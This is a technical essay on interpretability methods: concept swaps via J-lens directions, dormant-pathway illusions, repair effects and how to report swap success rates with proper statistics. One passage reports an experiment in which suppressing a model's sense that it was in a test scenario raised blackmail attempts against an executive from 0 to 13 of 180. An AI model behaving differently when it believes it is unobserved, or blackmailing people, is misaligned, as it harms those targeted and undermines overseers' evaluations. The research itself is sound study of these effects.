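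The injected-thought experiment partly addresses this. When Gurnee and colleagues injected only the remainder of a concept vector, Claude rarely reported the concept, even at several times the strength that worked for the J-space component. Without the injection, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant", a word already prominent in the J-lens on the prompt. Competition from that answer could explain part of the remainder's weak effect, but a clamp could not, because nothing held "elephant" in place.

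### Why Claude kept writing in Spanish

A swap could also succeed by steering the model towards anything related to the target. The language experiment is the best check on this, because one swap could affect several uses of the same information. Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages. For a Spanish one, exchanging "Spanish" and "French" had these effects:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
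|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The other passages gave much the same results.

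If the edit had only pushed Claude towards French, the continuation should have been especially easy to change, since French words could have appeared at every step. The edit was strong enough to have an effect, because it worked on the other questions. The yes-or-no task is weaker evidence about steering, since a push towards French words doesn't favour "No".

Two details weaken the contrast. A Spanish passage makes Spanish words overwhelmingly likely to come next, so a swap strong enough to change an author's name might still be far too weak to change the language of a sentence. Measuring the logits of French continuations would show whether the swap raised them at all. Gurnee and colleagues also applied the swap only at the question's tokens, so when Claude continued the passage, it could still identify the language from the passage's tokens, which the swap left unchanged.

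In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues did edit every token. Claude can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires some record of their length. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks, but it changed Claude's answer when they asked for the line's length. However, number words did not appear among the top J-lens readings during the line-break task, so the swap probably had little to exchange. Installing a fixed amount of "French" at every token of a Spanish passage would be a more demanding test than either experiment.

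Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, think the language result agrees with that theory. In the review by Dehaene and colleagues, they point out that the swap left routine tasks unchanged, as the theory predicts. The experiment itself supports the narrower claim that changing a readable concept can affect some tasks and not others.

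The injected-thought experiment has a similar control, which compares different points in the reply. After researchers injected the thought "lightning" into Claude's activations on the user's message, Claude produced the word when it reported the thought, but not earlier in its reply. A general push toward outputting "lightning" would have made the word more likely throughout.

Steering is harder to rule out when the model writes at length. In a test scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues ablated J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that the edit may only have stopped Claude from writing that it was in a test, and that Claude then continued from text without this remark. He still expects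 part of the effect to be genuine. Measuring only the next token after a swap avoids this problem.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

An edit can produce exactly the predicted answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a network that has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

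output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. Unit h₁ tracks the input but does not affect the output. Unit h₂ could change the output, but it is always zero, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch the second set into the first, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two sets differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched activations are therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is a perfect success by the standard of interchange interventions, but the edit left h₃ unchanged. The difference in h₁ determined the size of the edit, and the resulting change in h₂ changed the output.

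Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same phenomenon in real language models, both in factual recall and in completing a sentence with the right person's name. They don't reject the method altogether, and they show one case on the name task where an edit along one direction matches the circuit earlier researchers had found.

Directions from gradients, like J-lens vectors, can also mislead, because a gradient measures how the output would respond to a change in each unit, whether or not the model ever uses that unit. The gradient of the toy network's output is (0, 2, 1). Patching along it adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and again gives an output of 5, but 3.2 of the 4 points gained come through the dormant unit. Ablation doesn't expose the problem either. Removing the component along the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) from the original activations leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0,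 so the direction looks necessary as well as sufficient.

Directions taken from differences between ordinary activations are a better check. In the toy network, such a difference always points along (1, 0, 1), so it can't activate h₂. Gurnee and colleagues used such directions in their arithmetic experiment and changed the answer at the same depths where the J-lens showed each step. That is good evidence against a dormant pathway on that prompt. The 61 percent for J-space components is weaker evidence because they rebuilt those components from J-lens vectors, which could reintroduce a dormant part.

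Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it includes intuitive, desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions. They may be right about the definition, but their argument doesn't change the arithmetic of the toy network. Anyone who claims that a model ordinarily uses a direction still needs more evidence than a successful patch along it, although the patch does show that changing the component redirects the answer.

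### Activations the model never produces

Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that common interventions often move activations outside the range a model produces by itself. They distinguish harmless departures, which don't change behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

Even a modest swap can create an unusual activation. It replaces "spider" with "ant" along two directions but leaves everything else the model had worked out about spiders and webs. An ordinary prompt about ants wouldn't produce that combination. Checking the activation's length won't detect this, whereas the Mahalanobis distance can, because it takes account of which values normally occur together:

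D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose one coordinate measures "spider" and another measures "web". Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have the same Euclidean distance from the average, but D² is about 1 for the first and 20 for the second, because activations with more "web" and less "spider" than usual are rare.

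Double strength adds another risk because it can make the source concept's coordinate negative. The J-lens vectors describe the effects of very small changes, so a large edit uses them well outside that range. A swap that works only at double strength is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary runs than one that works at normal strength.

Researchers can check how serious this is by recording the "ant" coordinate on real prompts about ants and choosing a swap that stays within that range. They can also give the control edits the same Mahalanobis distance as the swap. If unusual activations in general caused the new answers, these controls should produce "6" about as often as the swap does. They almost certainly wouldn't, because disruption alone wouldn't specifically favour the number of legs on an ant. However, this test can't rule out a dormant pathway that specifically supports "6", so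 directions from ordinary activations are still necessary.

### Can a flexible enough method make any swap succeed?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises a more general objection. Testing whether a network follows a proposed series of steps requires an alignment map, a function that translates between the network's activations and the variables in those steps. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on the name-completion task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. The maps themselves performed the computation that researchers would have attributed to the models.

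This objection is weak against a J-lens swap, which is linear and uses vectors that were not fitted to the test answers. Choosing the layer band and strength after seeing the results can inflate the success rate only a little. Suppose a meaningless direction produces the target on 2 percent of prompts, and a researcher tries 30 independent settings on 50 prompts. The best setting would typically succeed on three or four, whereas the J-lens swap on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 35.

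An untrained model would make a useful control. A two-hop swap should fail there, because the model has learned no facts about ants. A naming swap might well succeed, since adding a direction that raises the score of "rugby" could make the untrained model output "rugby". This is another reason to put more weight on answers that differ from the swapped-in word.

The objection applies again if researchers respond to a failed swap by training more flexible directions until one works. The swap may have failed because the model represents the concept in a way that no linear swap can capture, but a more flexible method is also more likely to produce successes that reveal little about the model.

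### Why a swap might fail

Even with enough known facts and the right layers, a failure has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different test:

| Possible explanation | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The direction is wrong | Swap along a difference between average activations, with its J-lens part removed | This swap succeeds without the J-lens part |
| The edit is too weak | Raise the strength in small steps | The target's logit rises steadily until it passes the original's |
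| Another route carries the concept | Swap the J-lens part and the remainder separately, then together | Only the combined swap succeeds |
| Later layers repair the edit | Hold the swapped coordinates in place through the later layers | The source concept returns without the hold, and the swap succeeds with it |
| The model doesn't use the concept for this question | Make the same swap on a question that depends on the concept | The swap works there but not here |

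Copying the whole activation from another prompt is a quick first step, but because it replaces everything at once, it can't show whether a swap failed because it used the wrong direction or because the model has a second route to the answer. On Gemma's antonym task, for example, the copy succeeded, but this doesn't show whether the J-lens directions carried any of the useful information.

In Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda suggests one way a second route could arise. A shared direction is efficient if many parts of a network produce and read a concept. But if one circuit reads "basketball" only from one other circuit, the two could use a private direction that a general-purpose vector would miss.

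A second route is already active in the clean run, whereas repair is a response to the edit. McGrath and colleagues (2023) describe repair in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would encourage backups.

Suppose that ablating a component lowers the answer's logit by 5 when the researcher freezes all later layers at their clean outputs, but only by 2 when those layers can respond. The difference of 3 is the later layers' repair. This method doesn't suit a two-hop swap, because frozen layers couldn't retrieve the number of legs an ant has. Tracking the "spider" coordinate after the end of the band is more useful. If it rises again, the researcher can hold it at its swapped value and see whether the answer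 becomes "6". If the answer is still "8", another route is a more likely explanation than repair along that direction.

A concept can also be easy to read from the activations but irrelevant to the question. Nanda gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", a model retrieves many facts about him, including "Chicago" and "basketball", before it has processed the words "plays the sport of". Swapping Chicago for Boston shouldn't change the sport. If the same swap changed the answer to a question about Jordan's city, the swap's direction and strength would be adequate, and its failure on the sport question would be the correct result.

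A failed swap is easier to misread than a successful one. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a passage set in the past, and it used the right tense although "past" never appeared in the J-lens. The word did appear once they asked when the events took place. Swapping "past" for "present" would probably not change the continuation, but that wouldn't mean Claude wasn't keeping track of tense. The number words for which swaps never worked on Claude could be a similar case. Researchers could test whether the model uses the concept in a form that the J-lens misses by building directions from passages that differ only in tense, or from prompts that differ only in the number.

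## How should a swap result be reported?

Readers can only weigh the possible explanations for a failed swap if the researchers publish their settings and the outcome of each trial. Interpretability has no agreed standard for reporting these. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in statistics, researchers don't even agree on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete or generalises. The most useful guidance comes from studies of circuits, where small differences in method have led to very different scores.

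Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Its discoverers had reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with reasonable variations, such as replacing single connections instead of whole components, or editing every token instead of selected ones. Some versions gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. Even averaging the percentages for individual prompts, instead of calculating one percentage from the average logit differences, raised the score substantially. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same method. They recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely, because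 a score depends on the test as well as the circuit.

### Settings that another researcher needs

The same applies to swaps. A study of an open-weights model should include at least these details:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact revision, and whether it is the base or chat version | Developers can change the files behind a model's name |
| Precision | Number format and software versions | Rounding can decide which of two close answers ranks first |
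| Lens | Fitting code, corpus, number and length of texts, any rescaling of vectors | These choices affect the direction and size of the edit |
| Layer band | First and last layer, total number of layers, and the band as a share of depth | Layer numbers allow an exact repeat, and shares allow comparison between models |
| Swap rule | Formula, α, and which run supplies the coordinates at each layer | The same α can produce different edits |
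| Positions | Every token that the edit covers | A swap can work at one token and fail at another |
| Accepted answers | All tokens that count as the original or target answer | "6" and "six" may both be correct |
| Trials | Prompt, outputs, ranks and logits with and without the swap | Readers can apply a different cutoff or filter |

Numerical precision can change a top-1 result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Logits of 20.00 and 20.05 would both become 20, so the software would have to break the tie by an arbitrary rule.

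Rounding can also affect lens readings. *JLence* estimated some readings by making a small change to an activation and measuring the effect. On Gemma-2-9b, the error was 0.5 percent with a step of 0.1, but 33 percent with a step of 0.001. The smaller step produced a difference so small, relative to the numbers being subtracted, that rounding errors had a large effect on it. The documentation gives the number format, software versions and step size, so another researcher could find this problem.

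The fitting corpus matters too. In the same project, the author asked Qwen2.5-7B what it was afraid of and read its activations with the J-lens. The Chinese word for "unknown" had a probability of about 0.4 when the lens was fitted on a small corpus and 0.7 when it was fitted on a larger one from Wikipedia. How researchers compute the Jacobian can also change an intervention's strength. Gurnee and colleagues found that holding attention patterns fixed during the computation can give vectors whose removal has a larger effect on the output.

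A success rate applies to a particular set of prompts and interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, demonstrates this with a small image classifier and a simplified version of it. The test replaces some internal values in both networks with values from another image and checks whether the networks still agree. They agreed 98 percent of the time when each value had a 10 percent chance of replacement, but only 56 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. Asiaee therefore recommends stating how the researcher chose the inputs and interventions. For a swap, that includes the concept pairs, α, the layer band and the positions.

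### Which trials belong in the denominator?

Researchers often exclude prompts that the model answers incorrectly, or concepts that the J-lens doesn't show. Both filters are legitimate, but they change the claim. Suppose a study has 200 trials, with these invented results:

| Trials counted | Successes | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 76 | 200 | 38% |
| The model answers both the source and target questions correctly without a swap | 72 | 120 | 60% |
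| The answers are correct and the J-lens shows the source concept | 63 | 90 | 70% |

The 38 percent measures how often the method redirects the model on this set of questions, including those the model can't answer. The 60 percent is better evidence about how the model uses concepts, because it excludes failures due to missing facts. The 70 percent is the success rate when the model knows both answers and the source concept is already visible in the lens. Someone who wants to predict from lens readings which swaps will work needs this figure, but it doesn't describe concepts that the lens misses.

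Researchers should report the success rate over all trials and the rate after filtering, with counts for both. They should also say how many trials were excluded in each category, since a filter that removes mostly number words could raise the success rate by itself.

The filter should depend only on runs without a swap, and researchers should fix it before looking at the swap results. Otherwise, they could find a reason to exclude each failure. They also need to check for trials where the model mistakenly gives the target answer without a swap. Those trials can't count as successes because the swap had nothing to change.

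### Choosing the band and strength

Trying several bands and strengths is sensible, but reporting only the best result makes a swap look more successful than it is. Suppose the true success rate is 60 percent at every setting, and a researcher tests 20 settings on 50 prompts each. If the results are independent, the best setting would typically score about 73 percent by chance alone. In practice, the same prompts tend to succeed at neighbouring settings, so the inflation would be smaller but wouldn't disappear.

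The simplest remedy is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and measure success on another. The two sets should use different templates and, where possible, different concepts. If both contain questions about France, the researcher may choose a layer band that suits France and then test it on France. The headline result should be the success measured on the test prompts with the chosen settings, even if other settings do better on those prompts.

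If there are too few prompts to split, the researcher can widen the confidence intervals. Asiaee suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of settings. With 20 settings, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75 percent instead of 95 percent. For a rate of 73 percent on 50 prompts, this widens the margin from about 12 to 19 percentage points. Without a correction, the researcher should at least warn readers that selecting the best result makes the interval too optimistic.

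A comparison can still be fair when each condition is reported at its best setting. Gurnee and colleagues injected different parts of a concept vector, asked Claude what it detected, and reported each part at its most effective strength. This compared the parts on equal terms, but each rate is the highest from a sweep of strengths and may be somewhat inflated.

Publishing the full sweep also shows whether the result depends on one setting. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much circuits change with the method used to find them. On one task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they changed how they combined scores across prompts and which replacement values they used, and the two resulting circuits shared only 9 percent of their combined connections. They recommend varying the strength of the intervention and disclosing when a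 finding appears only under particular settings.

Their work was about finding circuits, so the 9 percent doesn't predict how stable a swap would be. But choosing a layer band from data can be similarly unstable. To check this, a researcher could draw many random samples from the selection prompts, choose the best band for each sample and report how often the same band is best.

Stopping an experiment when the result looks good is another form of selection. Asiaee gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest fixed-size interval has a margin of

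√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of trials and δ is the allowed error rate, here 0.05. To allow for repeated checks, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). For 50 prompts, this increases the margin from 19 to 35 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for most swap studies. A second method takes account of how much the results vary and can be much more efficient. In one test, it needed 64 trials instead of 1,141 to establish at least 90 percent agreement between two networks. It would help less with success rates near 50 percent, where outcomes vary most. For a set of 50 prompts, fixing the number in advance is easier.

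### How uncertain is a success rate?

With a fixed set of independent prompts, the Wilson interval is a good default. For a success rate p over n trials, its limits are

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 35 successes on 50 two-hop prompts give an interval of 56 to 81 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5's 27 successes give 40 to 67 percent.

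The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 0 or 100 percent. For 2 successes in 50 trials, it gives a range from −1 to 9 percent, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 1 to 13 percent. With no successes, the familiar formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the experiment proved the swap could never work.

According to the checklist in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), error bars should not extend into impossible values, and researchers should state what variation the bars cover, how they calculated them and what they assumed. For a swap, the variation usually comes from the choice of prompts. Repeating an edit on the same prompt should give nearly the same logits, so repeated runs don't count as new evidence.

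### Comparing results on the same prompts

The intervals for Sonnet and Haiku overlap, but that doesn't settle whether their success rates differ. Since both models answered the same prompts, a comparison should use the outcome of each prompt. Their totals are compatible with very different patterns, including these two:

| Outcome on a prompt | Sonnet succeeds wherever Haiku does | Each model has some successes of its own |
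|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 27 | 20 |
| Only Sonnet succeeds | 8 | 15 |
| Only Haiku succeeds | 0 | 7 |
| Neither succeeds | 15 | 8 |
| p-value from a paired test | 0.008 | 0.13 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the prompts on which the two models' outcomes differ. It measures how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if neither model had an advantage. An 8–0 split would be strong evidence that Sonnet does better, while a 15–7 split could easily happen by chance. A test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.10 in both cases, because it uses only each model's total.

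The same reasoning applies when researchers compare two bands, strengths or lenses on one model. Asiaee also recommends running both methods on the same trials and analysing the difference within each trial. In one comparison of simplified networks, the estimated difference was 3.3 percentage points. The margin was 6.7 points for the simple interval and 1.6 for the more efficient one, so only the second interval excluded zero.

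### When 192 trials are not 192 observations

Gurnee and colleagues' 192 trials used only 16 question templates and 16 source concepts, with 12 trials per template. If the model answers a template's questions using a computation that the swap doesn't affect, all 12 trials may fail for that reason. Treating them as independent would count one cause of failure 12 times.

The size of the problem depends on how similar the outcomes are within a template. If every template has m trials, and the correlation between two outcomes from the same template is r, the effective number of trials is roughly

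192 / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r is 0.3 and each template has 12 trials, the 192 trials contain about as much information as 45 independent ones. The margin around the 40 percent success rate would then be about 14 percentage points, instead of the 7 points we would get by treating the trials as independent.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. They draw 16 templates at random, allowing repeats, keep all 12 trials for each one and calculate the success rate. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95 percent of the rates as the interval. If the claim is only about countries, months, animals and number words, each draw should include four templates from each category. Because the same four concepts recur in every question within a category, the researchers should then repeat the procedure with concepts instead of templates and report the wider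 of the two intervals.

With only four templates per category, even this interval will probably be too narrow. It is also uninformative for number words, where every swap failed, because every resample of those templates gives a success rate of zero. The Wilson interval for 0 of 48 goes up to 7 percent, but it assumes 48 independent trials. Reporting no successes across four templates and four concepts, and then testing new ones, would be more informative. New templates and concepts usually improve an experiment more than further combinations of the existing ones.

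### The minimum set of results

No single number can distinguish a precise swap from a damaging one, so a study should report at least the following:

| Result | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Top-1 success | Counts, rate and interval, before and after filtering |
| Flip rate | Counts and rate, for the same trials as top-1 success |
| Target answer's rank | Median, quartiles and 90th percentile, with and without the swap |
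| Logit difference | Its distribution with and without the swap, plus the logits of both answers |
| Random-direction control | Success and flip rates for random edits of the same length at the same layers and tokens |
| Unrelated-concept control | Share of answers that stay the same when the prompt is about a third concept |
| General damage | Change in the model's predictions on ordinary text |

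The distribution of results matters because an average can hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit matched the full model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. Some of this variation may be real, since a model can process two similar prompts differently. A plot with one point per trial would show the variation.

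To measure general damage in their ablation experiments, Gurnee and colleagues ran the edited and unedited models on ordinary text and counted how often both had the same top next token. The measure needs a small change for swaps, because a spider–ant swap barely changes the activations on text about neither animal and would look harmless. A harder test adds an edit in the same direction, with the same length as the edits in the main experiment. Researchers should report both tests, since they measure different risks.

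Controls need results at every strength in the main experiment, because a stronger swap can also change more of the answers it shouldn't.

### An example of a results paragraph

The following paragraph reports invented data from an invented 32-layer model. The test set has 20 templates, five each for countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 concept pairs per template.

> On Model M (revision 3a7f, float32), J-lens swaps made the target answer the top output in 99 of the 180 trials where the model answered both the source and target questions correctly without a swap (55 percent; 95 percent interval 43–67, from resampling templates). Over all 240 trials, the success rate was 44 percent (33–55). The swaps covered every prompt token in layers 12–22 (38–69 percent of depth) at α = 1, with coordinates from the clean run. Of 24 settings tested on 60 separate prompts with different templates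 and concepts, this one had the highest success rate. The supplementary data include the full sweep and every trial. In the 180 filtered trials, the flip rate was 68 percent. The target answer's median rank improved from 22 to 1 and its 90th percentile from 400 to 35, while the median logit difference rose from −5.8 to 0.6. Random edits of the same length produced the target answer in 2 of the 180 trials and changed the top output in 9. The model kept its original answer on 51 of 60 questions about a third concept. On ordinary text, edits of the same length left the top next token unchanged at 97 percent of positions. Number-word swaps failed in all 36 filtered trials at both α = 1 and α = 2, and even at α = 2 the target answer's median rank improved only from 7 to 6. The experiment tested only J-lens vectors as number directions, so this result doesn't show that the model answers these questions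 without representing the number.
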